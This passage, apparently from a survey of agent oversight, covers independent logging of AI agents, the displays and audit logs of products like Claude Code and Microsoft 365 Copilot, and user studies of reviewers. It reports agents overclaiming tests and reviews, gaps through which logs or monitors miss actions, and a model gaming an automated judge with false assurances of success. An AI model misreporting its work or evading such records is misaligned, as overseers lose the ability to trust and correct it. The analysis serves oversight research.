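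An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it, but the model provider may hold another copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks produced the same findings from either source. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched.

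This evidence depends on the provider storing the calls, which it does not do for customers who have opted out of data retention. It also covers only what the model received and produced. In the example of the harness that falsely reported a passing test, the provider's copy would contain the false result but not the test program's exit status.

### Gateways in front of tools

Dai and colleagues' ledger is one kind of second writer. Others observe the agent from different places:

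| Second writer | What it observes | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model proxy | Requests to the model and its replies | What the tools actually did | The operator |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls that pass through it, and their results | Built-in tools and other routes | The operator |
| Operating-system observer | Processes, files and connections on one machine | The resulting state of outside services | Whoever administers the machine |
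| Log of the affected service | Requests that reached the service, and what it did with them | The rest of the run | The service's owner |
| Mutual records | Messages between the parties | Events that affect no message | Each party, for its own log |

A tool gateway is a server that passes calls between agents and outside tools. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. If a company runs many agents, each with its own tools, one gateway can record calls from all of them. *GatewayBench* (2026) notes that gateways have had little evaluation despite this central role.

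The content of a gateway's records matters as much as the gateway's location. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* runs as a separate process between the agent and a tool server and distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. If the server rejects a refund request, no refund has been issued, so the agent can safely correct the request and try again. If the server crashes, someone should check whether the refund went through before the agent retries.

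An auditor must also be able to match the gateway's entries with other records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of agents in regulated finance, describes auditors who had logs of tool calls but could not tell which calls had led to an unfavourable decision about a particular applicant. The developers solved this by requiring every call to include the applicant's case number, but they had to update each tool to accept and pass on the number. Including such an identifier from the start would avoid these later changes.

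A gateway records only the actions that pass through it. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway can reveal an unlogged message because all external email has to go through it. A coding agent has many more routes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a recorder of shell commands misses the files an agent reads and edits with its built-in tools. The researchers therefore added the agent's own event stream and compared snapshots of the files before and after each run. Since the event stream comes from the agent's software, the snapshots are the only independent evidence of those edits.

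### Observers in the operating system

A monitor in the operating system can record activity that neither the harness nor a gateway reports. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It captures messages between the agent and the model while they are unencrypted, along with the programs the agent starts and the files it opens. It needs no changes to the agent's code. In three tasks with Claude Code, it slowed the work by 2.9% on average.

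This kind of observer records events that logs inside the agent's software may miss. *Agent-Warden* (2026) gives two examples: a program that runs for only milliseconds, and one that keeps running after the process that launched it has ended. The payments agent's test script could start either kind of program, and the harness would log only the command that ran the script.

These events are hard to match to the agent's actions. An ordinary test run can open thousands of files, and *Right to History* (2026) points out that tools working at this level cannot by themselves connect those events to what the agent was doing. It proposes a tamper-evident record of whole agent actions, kept on the user's own hardware. Zheng and colleagues link events to model replies by tracing which process started which, checking what happened within half a second of a reply, and matching details such as file names.

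Those links break if the effect comes later. Suppose the payments agent writes a script that sends refund reminders and schedules it for midnight. The system's scheduler, rather than the agent, starts the script hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each file the agent writes and passing the label to any program that later opens or runs the file. An auditor could then trace the midnight reminders back to the model reply that led to them.

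AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It traced the delayed effects in both of Bao and colleagues' case studies, but they have not measured how often it misses a link or connects unrelated events. Investigators should therefore confirm the links it reports before relying on them.

### Services and other parties as witnesses

The owner of an affected service, such as a card processor, has the best view of what the agent changed there. Unlike most parties that run gateways, the service owner is also usually independent of the agent's operator. The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* do not provide a record written by a second party, because the harness signs them.

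*Notarized Agents* proposes a way for users to get a service's evidence without going through the operator. Under its Sello protocol, the service encrypts each signed receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner's encryption key is included in the agent's access permission, and a signature prevents the agent from substituting another key. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the result, which the owner can check against the operator's copies.

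The paper acknowledges three weaknesses in this approach. An action that doesn't call a participating service produces no receipt, a dishonest service can collude with the operator, and services currently have little reason to take part. For refunds, the card processor's ordinary transaction list may already provide most of the same evidence.

Two organisations can also keep records of each other's messages. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose members do not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it has sent and received. Any other member can request the log and replay it through a correct copy of the software. If the replay produces different messages, the log is proof of a fault. The messages are signed, so an honest member can also use them to defend itself against a false accusation.

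Replay requires software that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and language models generally do not. The design also has both sides keep signed copies of their messages, which an auditor could still use. If the payments operator denied sending a refund request, the card processor could produce the signed request.

Haeberlen and colleagues note that, even with mutual records, two dishonest members can hide messages they exchange, and a log cannot show whether an outside input was true. A faulty weather station, for example, can report a light breeze as a gale. Their system also needed many extra messages. If every fault had to be detected eventually, the number of messages grew with the square of the number of computers, which limited the system to networks of a few hundred. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allowed much larger networks.

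### Costs, privacy and honest operators

Keeping the ledger in *Hearsay* added little delay, with the proxy adding about a millisecond to a typical model call. For the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it was 2.78 times their size because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the system kept each version. Saving only the changes would remove much of that excess.

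Privacy is a more serious problem. A model proxy stores everything the model reads, which may include customer records or passwords from a configuration file, and an observer like AgentSight captures the same text after decryption. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on access and retention. To check a refund policy, a gateway could store the order, amount and grant without the customer's messages. But a gateway that kept only those fields could not help an auditor recover a test output that the harness had left out.

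The tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. Even in these short runs, the omission check reported differences in records that nobody had tampered with. Two aider records lacked the output of a summarisation step, and six Cline records contained shortened versions of long files that the model had read in full. Longer runs with repeated compaction would probably produce many more such differences, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

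The method also assumes that the agent cannot get around the recorders. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. They also gave the harness a separate database account that could not write entries in the environment side's name. An agent on a developer's laptop is usually far less restricted. Unless the operator closes the routes around the recorders, a match between the ledger and the record shows only that they agree about the actions that passed through the recorders.

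In *Hearsay*, the operator ran the second writer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that without a provider's copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control. That is enough for a company that wants to know whether its own harness is dropping tool calls, but a customer in a dispute with the company needs at least one record from outside it.

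## What deployed products show and record

Dai and colleagues built their ledger for an experiment, but most people who use an agent have only what the product displays during a run and what it saves afterwards. Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, both save more than they display. Each product's own software writes the record, so a user who doubts the product usually has no independent account to compare with that record.

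The table compares these two products with Codex, the code editor Cursor and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. "Not covered" means only that the comparison does not address that point. The comparison excludes GitHub Copilot, Antigravity and two personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

| Product | Shown by default | What someone can open | Who writes the log | Export | Check by an outside party |
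|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The report and one-line summaries of many tool calls | A detailed transcript of the session | Claude Code | The user has the file; administrators can also collect events | Documentation describes no independent check |
| Codex | Not covered | Not covered | Codex, for the events it exports | Administrators can collect events | Not covered |
| Cursor | A file's name while the agent reads it; one user of version 2.3 lost the name afterwards | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
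| Claude Cowork | Not covered | Saved transcripts | Cowork | Administrators can collect events | Not covered |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The answer | Chat history for the user, audit records for administrators | Microsoft's service | Administrators can export audit records; documentation does not mention ordinary users | Documentation describes no independent check |

### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

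Claude Code used to list each file the agent read, with the number of lines. In early 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes how a blog post by a developer called Yoshi set off an argument that spread to the forum Hacker News.

Suppose the payments agent reads three files before it edits the refund code. The old display would have shown the developer whether the refund module was one of them. The new one shows only the number of files, which would be the same if the agent had read three files from an unrelated payroll system.

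Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, gave Anthropic's reasons in the Hacker News thread. At launch, the product's model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and the output could overwhelm a terminal window. Some terminals also display long output very slowly. Cherny wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. Anthropic's staff had used the new design for more than a month, and Cherny said, without giving figures, that most users preferred it.

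Many developers in the thread disagreed. One, a chief technology officer, said that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business. This developer wanted to see in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place, then move on to other work. Another regularly used the file names to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved tokens. Several asked what anyone could do with only the number of files.

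The strongest complaint came from a developer who uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. This developer can't skim a long display as sighted users can and has to listen to every line. The count gave too little information, and the detailed mode gave too much because it added the agent's thinking, subagent transcripts and whole files. The old display had given a usable amount.

Anthropic kept the count as the default and changed the existing "verbose mode" to show file paths and search patterns. It moved thinking and subagent output to a separate transcript view. Because the mode kept its name, many people who rejected it were thinking of the old version. Cherny, posting as bcherny, later agreed that "we probably should have renamed it". The change also affected a developer whose scripts used the old verbose output for logging.

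Two small updates followed in mid-February. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1.45 displays the current file or search pattern under the summary while the agent works, and version 2.1.47 puts search patterns in quotation marks. These updates help a developer who is watching, but not one who comes back later. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the description of a community-made patch, explains that the product has the file names but discards them when it collapses the line. The patch keeps them, so the line becomes "Read 3 files" followed by the three paths. If there are more than three files, it shows the last path and the number of others.

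Another developer built claude-devtools, a program that reconstructs file reads, searches, edits and subagent activity from Claude Code's saved session logs. This was possible because Anthropic had changed only the display, so the information was still on the developer's disk. Needing extra software to read it comfortably is a mild form of access gap.

Cursor users had a similar problem, which was apparently unintended. Uzarowski (2026), in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, reported that the editor displayed a file's name while the agent was reading it, then left only the word "Read". Cursor's support called this an interface regression. A later reply suggested that an external tool server might be involved, but Uzarowski had already gone back to version 2.2 because of other faults and did not test this.

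### Too much output or too little

Full output and summaries both work poorly for a long run. Full output would fill the payments developer's screen with 25,000 characters of error traces from a single test run, and the agent may make hundreds of other calls. A summary is easier to read, but its designer has to guess what the user will need. Most of the developers who objected to "Read 3 files" wanted only a few file names.

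A display is better judged by whether it includes the facts that would change what the user does next than by its length. File names are such facts because they can show that an agent did not read everything it claimed to. In OverclaimBench, agents often claimed a full review after leaving files unopened. A list of the files they had read would have helped a user notice, but a count would have helped only a user who knew the total. The list would still omit files that the agent read through shell commands, unless the product could recognise those too.

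By the same test, a compact display should always include failed commands, the number of failed tests and a warning when the harness has shortened an output. The payments developer could then ignore most of the run and still see "3 failed". The display would not show a failure that a pipe had hidden from the harness.

In April, after the dispute, Anthropic (2026) introduced a "focus view" that shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the size of the changes, and the final response. This is convenient for long runs, but the user has to rely almost entirely on the agent's report.

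Claude Code has an optional feature called "You should know" that tries to pick out what the user has missed. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a second agent periodically rereads the conversation, including the tool results. It looks for one thing worth pointing out, such as a result that may be wrong or a compromise the main agent didn't mention. If it finds one, Claude Code shows a short note above the prompt box. The main agent doesn't see the note unless the user sends it.

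This could close some disclosure gaps. If the payments agent had the three failures in its context and left them out of the report, the second agent could point them out. But it has no tools, so it can't rerun the tests or open a file to find a failure that the main agent never saw. It also uses the same model as the session, so it may make some of the same mistakes. The feature is off by default, and each check adds several thousand billed tokens of instructions.

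A developer can check more directly by running the command themselves. In Claude Code, they can type an exclamation mark followed by a shell command, and the output appears on screen as the command runs. With `! pytest`, for example, the payments developer would see the test totals without relying on the agent's choice of command or its summary. The tests still run in the agent's working folder, so rerunning them in a clean copy of the code gives better evidence.

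### Session transcripts

A developer can read the transcript after a run. Claude Code saves it continuously while the agent works, according to Anthropic's documentation on sessions. Anthropic says the file can include the system prompt, tool descriptions and the project's instruction files as well as tool outputs, so a reader can check both what the agent was told and what it did.

Ctrl+O opens a viewer with more detail about each tool call. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, it expands calls to an outside service, for example, which the normal display reduces to a line such as "Called slack 3 times". Pressing Ctrl+E in the viewer shows all the content. In fullscreen mode, the user can also write the conversation to a temporary file and open it in a text editor, which makes it easier to search a long session for "failed".

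During the February dispute, one user found that the viewer showed detail for only the last four messages until the user pressed the second shortcut. Cherny said that it had once shown every message, but that many terminals struggled to display so much text at once. Critics blamed Claude Code's own display software instead, saying that terminals had handled large amounts of text for decades.

A transcript also can't contain output that the software lost before recording it. Version 2.1.47 of Claude Code fixed a fault that silently discarded the output of shell commands in certain Windows setups. An affected developer who opened the transcript to check test results might have found none. The agent probably didn't see the output either, which makes this an observation gap.

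If a subagent ran the payments tests, the totals are in the subagent's own session, which adds a step to finding them. According to Anthropic's changelog, a November update lets users reopen subagents that finished earlier in the session, even after restarting Claude Code. The developer can then check the work behind the line "refund logic fixed and tested", but has to suspect a problem first.

The transcript is weak evidence for anyone except its owner. Anthropic states that the file is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The user can edit it, delete it with a single command, or stop Claude Code from writing it.

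### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is one of the few parts of a run that the user must respond to before the agent can continue. It is useful only if it shows exactly what the user is about to allow. According to Claude Code's changelog, when the agent combined a change of folder with a second command, the prompt might show only an option to allow reading from that folder. A user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what else would run. Version 2.1.69, from March 2026, made the prompt show the second command too.

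Long commands create the same problem. Claude Code keeps a list of calls it recently blocked, which users can go back and approve. Since the end of October, it has not let users approve a call they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it. This is a sensible rule for any agent, because people can't consent to text they can't see.

A compact display should not hide approval prompts. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a study for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a competing design that draws these prompts in a separate layer, so switching between short and detailed output never affects them. The product can then summarise routine tool calls heavily without also summarising a request for approval to delete a database.

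Most products also let users approve a class of actions in advance, to avoid interruptions. In Claude Code, a user can allow a command once or permanently. A permanent approval covers later calls that the user may never see. Version 2.1.72 fixed a bug in which the "always allow" option proposed rules that were too broad for some commands. In the payments case, a developer who meant to allow one test command could have allowed related commands as well.

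The permission mode also determines which actions Claude Code asks the user to approve. One mode accepts file edits automatically, but Anthropic later made an exception for files that can run code, such as scripts that run when a terminal opens and the settings of common build tools. Claude Code now asks before writing these files in every mode except the one that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic (2026). An edit to such a file can have effects long after the session, so the risk depends more on what the file does than on how many lines change.

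In November, Anthropic stopped prompting users about tool calls made by "mods", add-ons that Claude can write itself, even when a user's rule would normally require a prompt. A user who sees no prompts therefore can't conclude that the agent did nothing that would normally need approval. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as do the organisation's policies, so a user who needs that assurance can forbid the action outright.

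The user's answer also has to reach the agent unchanged. In Cowork's cloud sessions, hooks (scripts that run automatically around tool calls) could replace the user's answer to a question before the agent read it, until Anthropic removed this ability in November. A replaced answer could have made the agent act on an approval the user never gave.

Even a clear prompt produces weaker evidence than a grant. How carefully people read prompts is a further problem.

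### Checkpoints and diffs

Checkpoints let a user undo the agent's edits. Anthropic says Claude Code creates one for every prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent. The user can pick an earlier prompt and restore the code, the conversation or both.

The feature covers much less than the environment state. It tracks changes made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools but not by shell commands. It usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, and it normally misses changes by other programs or sessions. It also skips files that are links to other files, but warns the user about them.

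Suppose the payments agent edits the refund code with its editing tool, then uses a shell command to update the database. If the developer rewinds, the old code comes back but the database stays as the agent left it. The service could then fail in a new way, because the old code was written for the old database. A successful rewind therefore does not prove that the system is back where it started. Anthropic recommends using Git for permanent history.

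A diff, which lists the lines added and removed in each file, is usually a better way to review code than the agent's description, but its source matters. In the unconfirmed Antigravity complaint, checking a diff that Git computed from the saved files, instead of the tool's own display, would have shown that the two new files were missing.

### Logs for administrators

A company with many developers can't read every transcript on every laptop. Claude Code can instead send events to a server the company chooses, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard. According to Anthropic's documentation, this export is off until someone enables it, and by default it leaves out prompt text and the content of tool calls.

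Without that content, the log can still show which tool ran, how long it took, how large the result was and whether the call succeeded. It also shows whether a saved setting, an automatic script or a person allowed the call. For the payments run, an administrator might see that a shell command failed at 10:02, but not that the command was pytest or that three tests caused the failure. This protects the developer's privacy, but the administrator can't tell from the log whether the report was accurate.

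Administrators can turn on the missing content, but Claude Code writes the event that contains a tool's output only when the call succeeds. A separate event records the failure and, with another setting enabled, the full error message. An administrator who searched just the output events for failed tests could therefore find only successful runs and conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

The export does handle long outputs well. By default it cuts them at 60 KB, but it marks them as cut, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, and records the original length.

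A company can set the address of the server that receives the data in settings that developers can't override, but before version 2.1.217 a developer could still redirect some of the data. A developer can also switch off a whole category of data unless the company locks that setting separately. An administrator who relies on these logs should therefore check that every machine is still sending them, because a laptop that sends nothing could mean either that nobody used the agent or that somebody turned off the export.

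Software faults can also leave gaps in the records. Before version 2.1.47, Claude Code running without an interactive screen did not send the event that records permission decisions. Often nobody is watching those runs, so the missing events were among the most useful. Anthropic says Cowork sends a similar event, which records whether a tool call was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from.

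Codex offers comparable logs. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) lists seven types of event. One records the approval policy and the restrictions in force when the session starts. Others cover requests to the model, decisions about tool calls, and the results of those calls. An auditor could use these events to check whether a command ran under the policy the company intended.

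Vaughan (2026) argues in another post, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, that such events let a company prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or a human click. The events cannot prove this, because Codex produces them itself and could omit a command. Vaughan also recommends sending the events to storage that prevents later changes, but this would not reveal an omitted command.

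To limit the volume of data, Vaughan suggests keeping a random 10% of it for routine monitoring. That is enough to estimate how often commands fail, but if approval events were sampled too, a single unapproved command would have a 90% chance of being left out of the log. A company that wants to use the log as an audit trail needs to keep all approval events.

Exported logs survive if the developer deletes the local transcript, but they still contain only what the harness recorded. Claude Code's logs and transcripts include an identifier for each request to the model, which could help an auditor match them with Anthropic's copies of the requests, if Anthropic still has them.

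These identifiers connect messages, requests and tool calls, but they don't connect a particular claim to its evidence. If a report contains the sentence "all tests pass", an auditor can find the message and the tool calls that came before it, but still has to work out which of those calls, if any, supports the sentence.

### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction automatically creates an audit record if the company has auditing enabled. The record lists the files and other items that Copilot used. It can also show whether Copilot read, created or changed each one, whether the action succeeded and whether a policy blocked it. It identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's reply but doesn't include their text. From this record alone, an administrator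 can see that Copilot opened a salary file for someone but not what it told them.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company, noticed in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without naming it in the audit log. Korman was testing a product that relied on the log. The omission could happen by chance in ordinary use, and a user could also cause it deliberately. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

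When Copilot opens a file for someone, the audit log records an interaction with Copilot, not an ordinary file access by that person. Korman considers this the right design, since the person didn't open the file directly. But it made the gap serious, because when the Copilot entry omitted the file's name, the usual list of file accesses didn't contain it either. An employee planning to join a competitor could have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones.

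Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on July 4. By July 10, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's system still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft completed the fix on August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a later, separate test in which the audit record correctly named the files Copilot had used. This single test confirms that the fix worked in the kind of case Korman described, but it can't rule out other omissions.

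Microsoft also stores a record of each Copilot interaction in the user's mailbox, and the same test showed that this record now includes the list of files. A programming interface provides a third source. Microsoft's software produces all three, so they are not independent of the company, but an investigator could compare them to find an omission in one. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a law firm's warning that files named in these records could become subject to demands in a lawsuit, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. A more complete record can therefore create extra work and legal risk for the company that keeps it.

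Korman and Microsoft disagreed most about whether to tell customers. Korman asked for a CVE, a public identifier that lets companies track a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to act to protect themselves, and that it would install this fix automatically. It later added that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating that would have led to a CVE. In a call on August 14, it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

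Korman accepts that the decision based on the rating followed Microsoft's policy, but thinks the policy is wrong. Some customers use the log to investigate employees, to provide evidence in court or to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data. Korman argues that these customers needed to know that their logs might be incomplete. The account of the exchange with Microsoft comes only from Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* repeats the main points, but its only source is Korman's post. Nobody has published a count of the affected records, so Korman's statement that a customer's log is "probably wrong" is a guess.

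Korman still has the better argument about notification, because people continue to rely on old log entries after the software is fixed. Microsoft's reasoning works for an ordinary software flaw, where customers are safe once Microsoft has installed the fix. This fix made new records more complete but did not add the missing names to earlier ones. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 could have searched its audit log, found no mention of the leaked file and cleared the person responsible. Without a notice from Microsoft, it would have had no reason to reopen the case.

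## How people and automated checkers use the records

A record protects a user only if someone checks it. Researchers found the gaps in Copilot's audit log by comparing it with Copilot's actions, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most people who supervise agents check far less than those researchers did.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards. To save time, they assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a language that had been new to them a month earlier.

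The last shortcut is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. These habits are less risky for small tasks, which are mostly what the developers delegated. Some developers were much stricter when other people's software depended on the code, and one read and approved every line. Reviewing every line is slow because the agent can change other parts of the code when asked to fix one problem, and the developer then has to read everything again.

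### Approving without reading

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

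The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier. But the decline within sessions fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Experienced users approve less by hand but interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%),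 and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many users are therefore watching, but these figures don't show whether they would notice a failure that looked like success.

Writing rules in advance might help users avoid fatigue. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

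The group that set rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than the group that had to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They let through 148 unrequested actions, about 60% of those they faced, and had approved 133 of them when prompted. The 20.1-point gap implies that the group that had to approve each action still let through roughly 40%. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference.

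### What reviewers miss

People also miss errors when they are checking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

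Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
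| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without asking what specifically could be wrong.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge might not have revealed this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero.

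People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

A reviewer can also go wrong by trusting a false record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 people in each. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. In another task, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth ticket price and estimated it in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked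 out the correct answer.

Watching an agent live can also cause people to miss things. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions on screen, and became more vulnerable to manipulative page designs outside the agent's immediate path.

### Whether better displays help

Much of a record is irrelevant to any one question. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their tool of the same name picks out the web pages that the answer depends on, highlights the relevant parts and keeps the agent's search filters in place so the user can continue from there.

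*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram with failed steps in red. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the log. All three studies compared the new display with an ordinary log:

| Study | Participants | Correct answers, ordinary log | Correct answers, new display | Average time |
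|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 | 76% | 95% | 100 s, down to 44 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 75% | 82% (not significant) | 168 s, down to 130 s, when correct |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 73% | 77% (no meaningful effect) | 233 s, down to 221 s |

Participants in the three studies had different tasks, which may explain why accuracy improved clearly only with VibeTrace. VibeTrace's participants answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a run, such as where an error occurred, while participants in the other two studies judged whether the agent's answer was right. A diagram makes a failed step easy to find, but an agent can reach a wrong answer without any step failing.

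The new displays also made people more confident. With HANSEL, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a 7-point scale, although people still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the tasks where the agent was wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, confidence rose most, from 3.64 to 4.82, when people accepted a wrong answer. The checklist may have contributed, because it was based on the agent's own account. A requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

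An earlier comparison in the same paper suggests the same thing. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps identified 39% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the checklist identified 65%, though the tasks were not matched for difficulty. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A display would probably help more if it listed what the agent assumed or failed to find, and if its ticks came from the environment instead of the agent.

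Limiting what an agent can attempt may help more than even a good display. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents. In that comparison, the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on how well users corrected them.

### Comparing claims with tool outputs

An automated checker can compare an agent's report with the whole record. It splits the report into separate claims, finds the tool outputs about the same object and version as each claim, and decides whether they support it. If the payments agent reports that all 40 tests pass, the checker looks for a test run after the last code change. If that run shows "3 failed, 37 passed", it contradicts the claim.

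FaithDetector, which works roughly this way, can catch fairly subtle mismatches. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more entries only if the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, which the simpler baseline missed.

A checker can't determine whether a claim is true if the evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but could not classify 56 of them because the records did not show the state of the work. FaithDetector has to label every claim faithful or unfaithful, so a gap in the record can cause it to raise a false alarm or miss an unfaithful claim. A third verdict, like Zhao's "undecidable", would let the checker show the user what still needs checking.

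Claims about what a result means are harder to check because the evidence may be genuine but insufficient. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated client, then reported that the program should "start normally". The program hung as soon as the user tried it. A checker can confirm that the test passed, but must know how the simulated client differs from the real one to judge the claim.

The checker may also share the agent's errors. If the harness cut the failures out of the test output, a checker that reads the same output will miss them too. A checker built on the same model may misread the same line. Suppose the agent and the checker each overlook 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both overlook only 4%, but if both tend to miss the same failures, the figure could be as high as 20%. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same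 prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement justifies more trust only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, which none of these studies measured.

A model trained against a checker can also learn to exploit it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict tool outputs. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate.

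### How many actions to check

If nobody can check everything, an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the agent's actions are bad. The chance that one randomly chosen action is fine is 1 − f, and the chance that n independent choices are all fine is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad action is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a fault rate of 1%, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching one needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 checks. A useful approximation is 3 divided by the fault rate:

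| Fault rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

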